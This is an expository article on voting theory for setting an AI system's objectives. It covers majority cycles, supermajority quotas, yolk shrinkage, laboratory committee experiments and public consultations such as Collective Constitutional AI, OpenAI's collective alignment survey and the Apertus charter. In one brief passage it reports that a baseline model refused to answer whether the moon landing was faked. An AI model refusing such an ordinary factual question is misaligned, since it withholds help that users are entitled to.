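In one dimension, if the outcome is the median, no proposal to change the electorate can win. In two dimensions, such proposals can form a cycle. Suppose one group of three has ideal points (1, 3.46), (1, −3.46) and (−5, 0), and another has the mirror images (−1, 3.46), (−1, −3.46) and (5, 0). Each group's points form an equilateral triangle, and the outcome is the centre of the voting group's triangle, which is (−1, 0) for the first group and (1, 0) for the second.

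When the first group is in charge, its members at (1, 3.46) and (1, −3.46) are 4 units from their own group's outcome but 3.46 from the second group's. They outvote the third member and transfer power to the second group, where two members have the same reason to return it.

The cycle arises under any rule that treats voters alike and whose outcome rotates with the ideal points when they all rotate together, because such a rule must pick the centre when the ideal points form an equilateral triangle. Examples include choosing the average of the ideal points or the centre of the yolk. In three dimensions, the same class of rules allows cycles of any length.

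Lageschulte and Nishimura prove instability, though not cycling, for a much wider class of rules. They assume only that if all voters share an ideal point, that point is the outcome. Their example has 27 voters, seven at each corner of an equilateral triangle and one at each of six points between the corners. Whatever outcome the 27 would produce, the 14 voters at two of the corners all prefer one of the six points. These 14 voters can get that point by voting to make the person there the only voter, and an electorate of one is always stable.

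These voters are short-sighted. In the six-person example, a merged electorate would choose (0, 0), which is 3.61 units from the two members who keep giving power away. Alternating between the two groups leaves them 3.73 away on average, so members who looked far enough ahead would prefer to merge. Lageschulte and Nishimura also expect that a commitment to keeping everyone's vote would help, but their model does not include such commitments.

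Newcomers who raise a new issue are especially at risk of expulsion. Suppose a council's members differ only over caution, and a group joins that takes a middle position on caution but also wants more deference. If its arrival moves the outcome toward more deference and leaves caution at the old median, every original member prefers the old outcome and would vote to expel the group. The group can protect itself by siding with the more cautious or the less cautious members, so that enough of them gain from its presence. If it would rather stay neutral, it needs a veto over membership.

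## Votes by thousands or millions of people

A developer could let all of a system's users vote on its objectives, instead of a council. The quota that guarantees a stable choice does not depend on the number of voters, so choosing weights for 20 goals would still require more than 95 per cent of the vote, which a public vote would hardly ever reach.

Quotas this high protect against the worst arrangement of ideal points, which a large electorate is unlikely to have. When the council of nine set weights on three goals, a six-vote quota could fail only if the members split into three equal camps. By the same argument, a 64 per cent quota can fail only if the electorate divides into three groups of 28 to 36 per cent each that want sufficiently different things.

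### The 64 per cent theorem

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that if opinions vary smoothly enough, no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite, however many dimensions there are. The mean voter is a possibly imaginary person whose ideal point is the average of everyone's. The result generalised a theorem they published in 1988.

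To prove this, suppose a rival point challenges the mean. With Euclidean preferences, the rival's supporters all lie beyond a flat boundary halfway between the two points, so they also lie beyond the parallel boundary through the mean. The rival therefore can't win a larger share of the vote than the largest share of voters that a flat boundary through the mean can leave on one side.

For ideal points spread evenly over a convex region, the mathematician Branko Grünbaum found that share in 1960. In *m* dimensions it is at most

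1 − (*m*/(*m* + 1))ᵐ.

The triangle of weights on three goals reaches this limit. Suppose a million users' ideal points cover it evenly, so that the mean gives each goal a third. The users who want more than a third on helpfulness fill a smaller triangle in the helpfulness corner. Its sides are two thirds as long as the full triangle's, so it has four ninths of the area. The other five ninths of users, or 55.6 per cent, want less than a third. A proposal to lower the weight on helpfulness to slightly below a third would therefore win under simple majority but fail under a 56 per cent quota. In *m* dimensions the least favourable shape is again a simplex, and the edges of the corner piece are *m*/(*m* + 1) as long as those of the whole simplex.

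Opinions are rarely spread evenly. A weaker assumption is that their density is concave, meaning that the density halfway between any two points is at least the average of the densities at those points. The limit is then the same as for an even spread in one more dimension, because spreading points evenly over the area under the graph of a concave density and keeping only their horizontal positions gives that density. The same holds in higher dimensions. Suppose users vote only on caution, and the number who want each weight rises steadily from none at 0 to a maximum at 100. The mean is 66.7, and 55.6 per cent of users want more than that. In one dimension the median, here 70.7, is the better choice because it wins under simple majority.

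| Weighted goals | Dimensions | Limit for an even spread | Limit for a concave density | Quota that always guarantees a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 55.6% | over 50.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 55.6% | 57.8% | over 66.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 57.8% | 59.0% | over 75.0% |
| 7 | 6 | 60.3% | 60.7% | over 85.7% |
| 20 | 19 | 62.3% | 62.3% | over 95.0% |

Both limits approach 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent, as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem also holds for log-concave densities (those whose logarithm is concave), including the normal and exponential distributions. In an exponential distribution, most people want little of something and a few want a great deal, and 63.2 per cent of people lie below the mean even in one dimension.

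When opinions are spread evenly over the triangle, a 64 per cent rule still lets users change most vectors. The core contains no vector that puts more than 40 per cent on any goal, because more than 64 per cent of the users would vote to lower that weight. The core therefore takes up at most 4 per cent of the triangle. For the council with three camps of three, by contrast, a seven-vote quota made every vector in the triangle between the camps stable.

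### Testing the assumptions

The theorem doesn't require Euclidean preferences. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, trace its assumption about preferences to the "intermediate preferences" that Jean-Michel Grandmont introduced in 1978. Each voter has a list of characteristics, such as the coordinates of an ideal point. For any two options, the voters who prefer the first must lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of characteristics.

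The dimension in the formula is then the number of ways in which voters differ, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. If views on 20 goals all followed from two traits, such as tolerance of risk and attachment to privacy, the limits for two dimensions would apply. Voters in Hollender and Kraiczy's model also have intermediate preferences, because each voter scores a response by a weighted sum of its features.

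The assumption about density is more doubtful. A concave or log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, so it excludes opposing camps. If 70 per cent of the users are close together and the other 30 per cent are far away, the mean falls in the gap between them, and the 70 per cent will vote to move away from it. Some other point may still be in the core, but the theorem can't be used to find it. With three tight camps of equal size, the core is empty under a 64 per cent rule however many people vote, since any two camps have 66.7 per cent of the votes.

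A popular default breaks the assumption but makes stability easier. If 40 per cent of the voters accept a system's published weights as their ideal, at most 60 per cent will vote to replace them, so the weights can't lose under a 64 per cent rule. Such stability could reflect voters' inattention as much as their agreement.

Even if a developer knows that the mean is safe, skipping the vote and adopting the average of everyone's stated ideal weights would encourage exaggeration, because an extreme answer pulls the average further. One person among a million has almost no effect, but a campaign that persuaded 100,000 people to overstate their wishes by 30 points would move the average by 3 points.

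### How the yolk shrinks

Under simple majority, a large electorate almost never has a core. How much this matters depends on the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, because one vote can move the outcome at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, showed that if voters are drawn at random from a centred population, the radius of their yolk tends to zero with probability one as the sample grows, and the yolk's centre converges to the population's centre. This holds in any number of dimensions and for odd and even numbers of voters.

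A population is centred if there is a point such that every flat boundary that misses it has less than half of the population on the side away from the point. In *The Instability of Instability*, Tovey (1991) gives the normal distribution and uniform distributions over a parallelogram or an ellipse as examples, but doubts that real populations are perfectly centred.

An even spread of users' preferred weights over the triangle is a counterexample. Half of the users want more than 29.3 per cent on helpfulness and half want less, and the same goes for the other two goals. These three median lines all miss the centre, where each weight is 33.3 per cent, and the circle that touches them has a radius of about 5 percentage points. Tovey proved that the sample's yolk doesn't shrink to zero in such a population, so the radius would still be about 5 points with a million users. An agenda setter could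 then hope to move the weights up to 10 points further from the centre with each vote.

Tovey's theorem doesn't give the rate at which the yolk shrinks, but several political scientists have measured it in simulations. Miller recounts that David Koehler, Simon Hug and Thomas Bräuninger drew ideal points from a uniform distribution, and that he repeated the exercise with normal distributions as well. Beyond about a dozen voters, the average radius falls steadily. With several hundred voters, the radius is about a quarter of its size in most small groups, and the yolk's area is about 6 per cent as large. In larger groups, the radius seems to fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. If the pattern continues, the yolk for a million voters would be about one forty-eighth as wide as the yolk for 435.

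The square root comes from sampling error. Each median line marks the position of the median voter in one direction, and the typical gap between a random sample's median and the population's median is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Suppose the weights that people want are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a million voters, the typical error in any one direction is about 0.0125 points, and the yolk's radius should be of the same order. If the radius were exactly 0.0125 points, moving the outcome 20 points from the centre would take at least 800 majority votes.

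Computing a yolk exactly takes a lot of work, and the shortcut of using only the median lines through two or more ideal points can give misleading results. McKelvey and Tovey (1991) proved in *Approximation of the Yolk by the LP Yolk* that, in two dimensions, the shortcut becomes accurate for large samples from a smooth distribution over a convex area. Their proof covers the kinds of distribution in the simulations, but not separate clusters.

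### Voters who ignore small gains

With a small yolk, every change that wins a vote either brings the outcome closer to the centre or takes it only slightly further away. In the second case, some members of the majority gain very little and may not bother to support the change. Tovey's 1991 report proves that if voters support a change only when it brings the objective closer to their own ideal by more than some fixed amount, the probability of a core tends to one as a centred electorate grows. This holds for any positive amount, however small, and any number of dimensions.

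For electorates that aren't centred, the amount has to be larger. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, proved that for any set of ideal points, there is a core if voters ignore gains no larger than the yolk's radius *r*. If they ignore gains up to some amount *e* that is more than 2*r*, there are also no cycles. Every successful proposal then brings the outcome at least *e* − 2*r* closer to the yolk's centre, so an agenda setter can't lead the voters outwards.

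For the million users spread evenly over the triangle, the even split of weights becomes stable once they ignore gains of up to 5 points or a little more. Cycles disappear once this threshold rises above about 10 points. If users ignored gains of up to 12 points, any chain of votes starting from weights of 80, 10 and 10 would reach a stable choice within 25 votes. But they would also leave many poor choices in place, a drawback similar to that of a high quota.

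Requiring every proposal to differ from the current objective by more than 2*r* also creates a core, but Tovey shows that votes can still cycle if the steps are large enough. A minimum gain works better than a minimum step because it ensures that every supporter benefits noticeably.

In one version of Crès and Tvede's model, voters are reluctant to change and accept an alternative only if it cuts the distance to their ideal point by a certain percentage. Crès and Tvede simulated electorates with ideal points placed at random around a circle, with nobody in the middle. The thresholds they report imply that the circle's centre is stable in a typical electorate of 50 if voters ignore improvements of less than about 8 per cent, and in a typical electorate of 300 if they ignore improvements of less than about 1.5 per cent.

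More dimensions can even make voting more stable. When there are many more dimensions than voters, ideal points drawn at random on a sphere lie in almost perpendicular directions from its centre, so no proposal can bring every member of a majority much closer to what they want. Crès and Tvede's limiting result implies that with 100 such voters, the average of the ideal points is stable if everyone ignores improvements of less than about half a per cent. Their model assumes that ideal points are independent across dimensions, but people's views on different AI objectives are probably correlated.

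### Two camps of almost equal size

Miller's example of a polarised electorate has 435 ideal points, 218 in a cluster on the left and 217 in one on the right. This closely resembles voting patterns in the modern US House of Representatives. Almost every median line runs from one cluster to the other through a small area about midway between them, so one might expect a small yolk there.

The vertical median line, however, runs along the inner edge of the left cluster, far from the midpoint, because a vertical line through the gap leaves 218 points on the left, more than half. The yolk must touch this line as well as all the slanting ones, so it is large and lies against the left cluster. If one voter moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would jump to the other side.

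Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* gives upper bounds on the size of the yolk. One simple bound is that the yolk is never larger than the smallest circle that holds a majority of the ideal points. A line that misses such a circle has a majority on one side, so it can't be a median line. In the polarised case, the yolk is therefore at most as large as a circle around the left cluster. Drawing more voters from the same population wouldn't make the yolk shrink to nothing. Even a population split exactly in half isn't centred, because a boundary elsewhere in the gap still has half of the people beyond it, and Tovey's condition requires less than half.

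Under simple majority, the 218 on the left can pass anything they all agree on, but if one of them joins the 217 on the right, the right gains that power. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a similar jump in reward models. If voters form two camps and the model must follow the majority in every comparison, it has to switch from one camp's ranking to the other's when their shares cross 50 per cent.

A slightly higher quota removes this sensitivity. The polarised electorate has a core when a change needs 230 votes, or 52.9 per cent. A point about midway between the clusters can stay undefeated because a move to the left attracts at most 218 votes, a move to the right attracts at most 217, and moves up or down split both clusters roughly in half. Either cluster would need about a dozen voters from the other to win a move towards its own side.

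The same margin would protect a panel chosen by lot to set an AI system's objectives. Suppose a population is split exactly in half and the panel has 1,000 members. One camp will almost always get more seats by chance, about 25 more on average. Under simple majority that camp would choose the objectives, though another draw could as easily have favoured its opponents. With a quota of 550, one camp or the other would have enough seats to act alone in only about two draws out of a thousand.

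### A hundred dimensions and a 50.01 per cent quota

With 500,000 voters and a quota of 50.01 per cent (250,050 votes), Saari's limit of 2*q* − *n* dimensions for a robust core is 100. A quota only 49 votes above a bare majority can therefore support a robust core with 101 weighted goals. A quota of 51 per cent reaches the same limit with 5,000 voters, and a quota of 60 per cent reaches it with 500.

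An electorate of this kind has to be constructed carefully. One way is to put one voter's ideal point at the intended core and arrange the other 499,999 around it so that every flat boundary through the core has at least 249,950 of them strictly on each side. A lemma that David Gale published in 1956 shows that this is possible in 100 dimensions. Any rival then loses the votes of at least 249,950 people and the voter at the core, which leaves it at most 250,049 votes, one short of the quota. Small changes in the ideal points don't alter these counts.

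Half a million voters drawn at random would almost certainly not be so well balanced. Even if the population is perfectly centred, a boundary through its centre typically has a few hundred more than half the voters on one side, and in 100 dimensions some boundaries are much more lopsided. Choosing a better point than the centre can't correct all of them at once. A margin of 50 votes is therefore far too small, but a quota one or two percentage points above half would probably be enough.

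At the other extreme, the 500,000 users could form 101 equal camps, each wanting a different goal to have the largest weight. A stable choice would then need a quota of about 99 per cent, or 495,050 votes. So with the same voting rule and number of goals, the quota needed can range from just above half of the users to nearly all of them. Before choosing a quota, a developer would have to find out how the users' opinions are distributed, for instance by asking a random sample for their ideal weights and looking for separate camps.

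## Laboratory committees that vote where no stable point exists

If the core is empty, some majority always wants a change, and McKelvey's theorem implies that a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Political scientists have studied how far real committees actually move since the 1970s, by paying small groups of people to vote on points in a plane.

### Fiorina and Plott's 65 committees

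In the best-known of these experiments, *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran 65 committees of five people, most of them students. The options were points on a fine blackboard grid with two unlabeled axes. Each member had a private payoff chart, with the highest payment at an assigned ideal point and smaller payments further out. Members could tell one another which points they preferred but not how much money they would earn.

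A session began at a point where everyone's pay would be low. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. Voting continued until a majority chose to adjourn, and the last point adopted determined everyone's pay.

Palfrey's *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014) describes three series of committee experiments by Fiorina and Plott. The 40 committees in the first series and the 10 in the second had a core because the members' ideal points balanced as Plott's conditions require. For the 15 committees in the third, Fiorina and Plott moved the central member's ideal point a short distance, which emptied the core.

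Only 7 of the 40 committees in the first series and 3 of the 10 in the second ended exactly at the core, but the others tended to end near it. In the second series, the core was at (61, 69) and the average outcome was at (60, 72). The core fitted the results better than any of the 15 other theories that Fiorina and Plott tested.

They had expected much more disorder without a core. Outcomes in the 15 third-series committees were more scattered than in well-paid committees with a core, but they still fell in one central region. Their variance was less than half that of outcomes in the first series' low-stakes committees, so lowering the stakes scattered outcomes more than removing the core did. Plott later found the same patterns in committees of 23 to 45 members.

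### Coalitions that bid for members

Fiorina and Plott wondered whether an undiscovered theory could explain the clustering. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Winer (1978) proposed a candidate the same year in *The Competitive Solution for N-Person Games Without Transferable Utility*, which treated possible coalitions as rivals that bid for members.

For example, principals A, B and C might have ideal points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). A and B could agree on a setting between their ideal points, but B would leave if C offered something better. The offers balance when each principal does equally well in either coalition open to them. Here A and B would offer (1.76, 0), A and C would offer (0, 1.76), and B and C would offer (3, 3). A is 1.76 units from both of its offers, and B and C are each 4.24 units from both of theirs. The competitive solution consists of these three settings, so it predicts which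 coalition will form as well as where it will settle.

According to Palfrey, the competitive solution did fairly well in committees that voted on points in a plane. But when McKelvey and Ordeshook gave committees a short list of separate options in 1983, the results clearly contradicted it, partly because members responded to how much they stood to gain, while the competitive solution uses only the order of their preferences. The core also uses only that order, and in one set of vote-trading experiments by McKelvey and Ordeshook, committees chose it less than half the time.

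### The uncovered set

A point *x* covers a point *y* if *x* beats *y* and also beats everything that *y* beats. The uncovered set consists of the points that no other point covers. Peter Fishburn and Nicholas Miller introduced the idea for finite lists of options in 1977 and 1980. (When ties are possible the definition needs more care, and Duggan (2011), in *Uncovered Sets*, distinguishes three main versions.)

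For A, B and C, the setting (2, 0) covers (2, −1.9), the first step in the agenda setter's path to very low deference. All three principals' ideal points are closer to (2, 0) than to (2, −1.9), so any two who prefer (2, −1.9) to some third setting also prefer (2, 0) to it. The same argument works for every setting outside the triangle of ideal points, so the uncovered set lies inside the Pareto set.

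An uncovered point beats every other point directly or through one intermediate point. So if it loses a vote, its supporters can restore it within two more votes, as long as they get to make the proposals. Covered points lack this protection, so members who look ahead have a reason not to propose them.

The yolk gives a second limit when the number of voters is odd and preferences are Euclidean. Let *c* be its centre and *r* its radius. By the two-radius bound, a point *x* beats a point *y* if *y* is more than 2*r* further from *c* than *x* is. In particular, *c* beats every point more than 2*r* away.

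Let *y* be a point more than 4*r* from *c*, and let *z* be any point that *y* beats. If *z* were within 2*r* of *c*, it would be more than 2*r* closer to *c* than *y* is, so it would beat *y*. Therefore *z* must be more than 2*r* from *c*, and *c* beats *z* too. Since *c* beats *y* and everything that *y* beats, *c* covers *y*. Hence every uncovered point lies within four yolk radii of the centre. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) also gives this bound.

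How much this bound rules out depends on the committee. After the fourth of the five principals moved from (0, 5) to (1, 5), their yolk had a radius of about 0.25, so their uncovered set lies within about one unit of the yolk's centre, on dials 40 units long. For A, B and C, four radii is about 7 units, which covers the whole triangle, so the bound rules out nothing that the Pareto limit doesn't already. For nine members spaced evenly around a circle, the yolk's radius is about 17 per cent of the circle's, so the bound allows uncovered points up to 69 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle.

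Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, proved that the uncovered set cannot suddenly expand when a small change in preferences destroys a core that beats every other point. This could explain why a small shift in one ideal point had only a small effect in Fiorina and Plott's third series. The uncovered set also shrinks towards the centre as the electorate grows, if voters' ideal points are random draws from a symmetric distribution.

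### Testing the uncovered set

For years, nobody could test the idea properly because the exact shape of the uncovered set was too hard to calculate. McKelvey suggested in 1986 that a computer could compare every point on a grid with every other, and by the late 1990s desktop computers were fast enough to do this. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12 of Fiorina and Plott's 15 committees without a core ended inside the uncovered set, and one more ended just outside it.

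Bianco, Itai Sened and other colleagues then ran 103 new sessions, some with five members and some with 35. The sessions followed much the same rules as Fiorina and Plott's, except that the experimenters chose at random who could make the next proposal. The five-member committees used computers and could exchange anonymous messages. The larger ones used paper and had little or no communication. The experiments used two layouts of ideal points for each committee size.

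| Layout | Committees | Ended in the Pareto set | Ended in the uncovered set | Ended in it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first layout | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five members, second layout | 28 | 26 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first layout | 25 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second layout | 22 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the uncovered set filled about 64 per cent of the Pareto set. In the second layout it filled only 18 per cent, so about 5 of the 28 committees would have ended in it if they had picked points at random from the Pareto set, and 17 did. The 35-member committees ended exactly inside it less than half the time.

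In the second layout, three of the five members had ideal points very close together. In seven of the committees that missed the uncovered set, these three agreed on a point among themselves and adjourned. In four others, the committee seemed to be looking for an outcome fair to everyone. The uncovered set lay mostly between the three and the other two members, so a committee would reach it only if the two won over one of the three.

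Across 272 committees run by eight research teams, 93 per cent of the outcomes were in the uncovered set. But several of those experiments had widely spread ideal points, which produce a large uncovered set. Palfrey similarly objects that, without a core, the uncovered set often takes up so much of the Pareto set that it predicts little. When there is a core, the uncovered set shrinks to that one point, which few committees hit exactly.

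A narrower rival prediction is the strong point, the point that the smallest set of alternatives can beat. Bianco and colleagues divided the plane into four quadrants around it. If only closeness to the strong point mattered, each quadrant should have contained about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, the quadrants that contained more of the uncovered set had significantly more outcomes, in the statistical sense.

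The same researchers traced several debates in the US Senate, including one in 1974 on school funding and racial integration. Amendments moved each bill into the estimated uncovered set, and the final version was also in it. This evidence is weaker because researchers infer the senators' positions at least partly from their votes on the amendments, which the theory is supposed to explain.

### Fairness, focal points and the decision to stop

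Fairness is probably the most serious rival explanation. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller noticed that in an earlier experiment with three-person committees, the core had also paid everyone reasonably well. They designed a version in which the core was not the fair option, and 8 of 10 committees chose the fair option. Later experiments kept the uncovered set in the same place while varying how fair the available outcomes were, and the results gave strong evidence that motives beyond self-interest played a role.

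People can also misjudge what is fair. In the 1978 experiments, members often assumed that everyone had the same payoffs. Sometimes members at the edge of the group pleaded for a better deal, and could end up with much more money than the central members who had given in to them.

Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein proposed an explanation that doesn't involve fairness. They assumed, much as Tovey did for large electorates, that people ignore gains below some threshold. They estimated the threshold from their own experiment and applied it to older ones. With that threshold, exactly two options were stable in Eavey and Miller's committees, the core and the fair one. The theory also explains why higher stakes reduced the scatter, since bigger payments push more gains over the threshold.

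A committee might also converge on a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because it stands out, such as the middle of the grid or a pair of round numbers. Leaving the axes unlabelled removes some focal points but not these. The experiments with five members are a better test, because the two layouts used the same grid and differed only in one member's ideal point. Bianco, Sened and colleagues report in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* that when preferences shifted, the outcomes moved with the uncovered set. A focal point fixed on the grid can't explain that, but one that depends on the members' ideal points, such as their average, might.

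Committees could also look stable only because they ran out of time. Experiments published in 2018, using two of Fiorina and Plott's layouts, compared three ways of ending a session. Outcomes differed little between sessions that ended when members voted to adjourn and sessions that ended after a fixed time. When the chair decided when to stop, outcomes were better for the chair, and voting could last more than three times as many rounds.

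The stopping rule can still matter in other ways. In 17 of Fiorina and Plott's 40 first-series committees, some proposal beat at least five alternatives but did not become the final decision. If the experimenters had stopped at the first proposal to beat five alternatives, as other experimenters had, those 17 outcomes would have been different, assuming the members otherwise behaved the same way.

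Charging for changes has mixed effects. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member a fee each time a proposal passed. In theory, even a small fee gives Fiorina and Plott's third layout a core. But when a core already existed, fees made the outcomes more scattered, and a few committees never left the bad starting point. Some members seemed to vote against changes that would help them because they feared having to pay for further changes later.

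Reluctance to abandon partners also adds stability. William Bottom and colleagues found that reaching the core sometimes required members to form a coalition and then break it, which many were unwilling to do. If the principals of an AI system sent software agents to vote for them, both this reluctance and the habit of ignoring small gains might disappear. An agent told to get as close as possible to its principal's ideal point would have no reason to refuse a gain of 0.07, which was enough for A to join the first step away from (2, 2).

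### What the stability means

In 1980 the political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorems that politics was "the dismal science" because, without equilibria to predict, "we cannot know much about the future at all". If every outcome loses to some other outcome, the members' preferences don't determine the result, and whoever controls the agenda may do so instead.

Riker's favourite example was a 1956 debate in the US House of Representatives. A majority preferred a bill on federal aid to schools over no bill. Republicans and northern Democrats preferred to amend it to deny money to segregated schools, and the amendment passed. Republicans and southern Democrats then preferred no bill to the amended one. Critics have questioned how Riker inferred the members' preferences, and one of them, John Wilkerson, thought the danger from such amendments was minimal.

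Laboratory evidence partly supports Riker's view of the agenda. Wilson compared two voting orders in committees that had no core. When each new proposal faced the latest winner, committees often cycled, and none ended at the original status quo. When the status quo was voted on last, 8 of 12 committees kept it, and the other four ended at a point that could beat it directly. In another experiment, Wilson let one member control which proposals came to a vote, and the outcomes moved significantly towards that member's ideal point.

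In a 1981 article, *Why So Much Stability*, Gordon Tullock pointed out that real legislatures don't cycle endlessly but pass laws that usually last. He thought vote trading explained much of this. He had argued in 1967 that with many voters, any cycling would stay within a small central area where further changes are hardly worth the effort. The work on shrinking yolks supports that argument for large, centred electorates, but less so for a council of three or five, whose yolk may be large.

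McKelvey also came to think that his theorem made majority rule look more chaotic than it is. He showed in 1986 that several different procedures lead to outcomes in the uncovered set, including two-candidate elections and votes on a known agenda by members who look ahead. On this view, the members' preferences limit what an agenda setter can choose, but the limits can be loose. In the first layout with five members, they would have left an agenda setter nearly two thirds of the Pareto set.

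Fiorina and Shepsle questioned whether a science of politics needs equilibria. In their view it needs regularities, which an equilibrium doesn't always produce. They distinguished between outcomes that attract a group and outcomes that hold it once it is there. In one of their examples, four voters choose among five options, and a change needs three votes. Four of the options beat one another in a cycle, and the fifth is everybody's third choice. The fifth is in the core because it ties two to two with each of the others, but for the same reason it never replaces any of them, so the group ends up with it only if it starts there.

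Most of the small committees chose outcomes in the uncovered set, but Bianco and colleagues found that these outcomes were not necessarily stable, because majorities still wanted to move to other points in the set. An observer could predict the region but not the exact point. That may be enough for a science, as Fiorina and Shepsle hoped, but principals who disagree about points within the region would still care who made the last proposal.

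A single laboratory session also can't test all of Riker's argument. He thought that the rules that hold a decision in place are themselves products of voting, and so are no more secure in the long run than the decision. Laboratory committees can't change their rules, their membership or the set of options, and their session ends once they vote to adjourn. Fiorina and Shepsle note that losers in ordinary politics can leave, propose new alternatives, raise a new issue, change the rules or take the decision to another body. A principal who lost a vote on an AI system's objectives could try any of these before the next version came out.

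From 1996, Israelis elected their prime minister on a separate ballot, a change that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had made to strengthen the office. Bianco and colleagues estimate that in the Knesset elected in 1992, the Labor Party's position beat every alternative, so the uncovered set was a single point. The second ballot freed people to vote for smaller parties, and the uncovered set of the new parliament was much larger, although voters' positions had hardly moved. The Knesset became so hard to govern that a large majority of its members voted in March 2001 to restore the old system.

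## Public votes on a model's principles, one issue at a time

Members of a laboratory committee could propose any point in the plane, so a single motion could change both coordinates. By contrast, when AI developers have asked the public about a model's principles, people have mostly judged one principle at a time. Separate votes avoid majority cycles, but they give a lot of power to whoever writes the questions.

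### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

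Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or off-topic. Participants cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, so most people never saw most of the statements.

The software grouped participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. For each statement, the organisers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They ranked the statements by this product and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest product among the selected statements was 0.723.

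If the two groups support a statement equally, it needs just over 85 per cent agreement in each to pass. A statement that 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other support scores 0.57 and fails. The rule resembles a supermajority requirement in each of two legislative chambers, except that people's votes determine which chamber they belong to.

The organisers merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The result, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), has 75 principles. Huang and colleagues report that some of the statements that failed for lack of consensus set the common good against individual liberty.

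Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's and one with its own. The two texts shared about half of their ideas, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and language. It also explained why the evidence shows that the moon landing was real when asked whether the landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

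This was an experiment, and Anthropic still writes the constitution for its Claude models. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the 79-page version from January 2026 sets out the company's own intentions for Claude.

### OpenAI's survey and a Swiss charter

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who reviewed five to 20 prompts each, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their choice. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

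Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The amendments concerned particular rules, but participants had ranked whole responses, each of which mixed many qualities, and were not asked to approve the amendments. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, so they could favour allowing erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety.

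In the same study, participants also rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). When criteria are rated separately, the approved ones can conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one approved criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Some of these criteria may have been approved by only one person, because criteria written by participants were rated only by the people who wrote them. OpenAI also published a shorter list, compiled by a language model and human reviewers, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

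The Swiss developers of the open language model Apertus drafted a charter of 11 articles and asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each one, according to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025). With neutral answers excluded, agreement averaged 97.3 per cent. The least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, got 92.6 per cent.

For each of the 11 articles, more than half of the answers were "always" or "definitely yes". But a model can't always follow both an article on preventing harm and one on respecting users' choices, because the two conflict on some requests. People rated each article separately, so they didn't have to choose between them as they would if they had to divide 100 per cent of the weight among goals.

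The survey asked residents to rank the articles by importance. Factual accuracy and sound reasoning ranked far above the rest, and the article on resolving conflicts between values was near the bottom. For training on controversial topics, however, the developers gave another language model the full charter and had it score responses from 1 to 9. The instruction included no weights, so that model made the trade-offs based on its own reading of the text.

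Other recent consultations have been larger or more deliberative. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries in six dialogues during 2025. In November 2025 Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, held an online discussion of AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India, who received briefing materials, put questions to experts and talked in small groups.

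### Why separate votes settle

Each statement covers one dimension of the AI's behavior. Someone who agrees that the AI should be more cautious is asking for more caution with everything else unchanged. Voters can't offer to accept more caution in exchange for more deference, because no statement covers both.

Political scientists have studied this arrangement in legislatures. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) examined how committees, the division of subjects among them, and rules about which amendments are allowed limit the changes that can come to a vote. These limits can make an outcome stable even when majority preferences alone would not, and Shepsle called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium.

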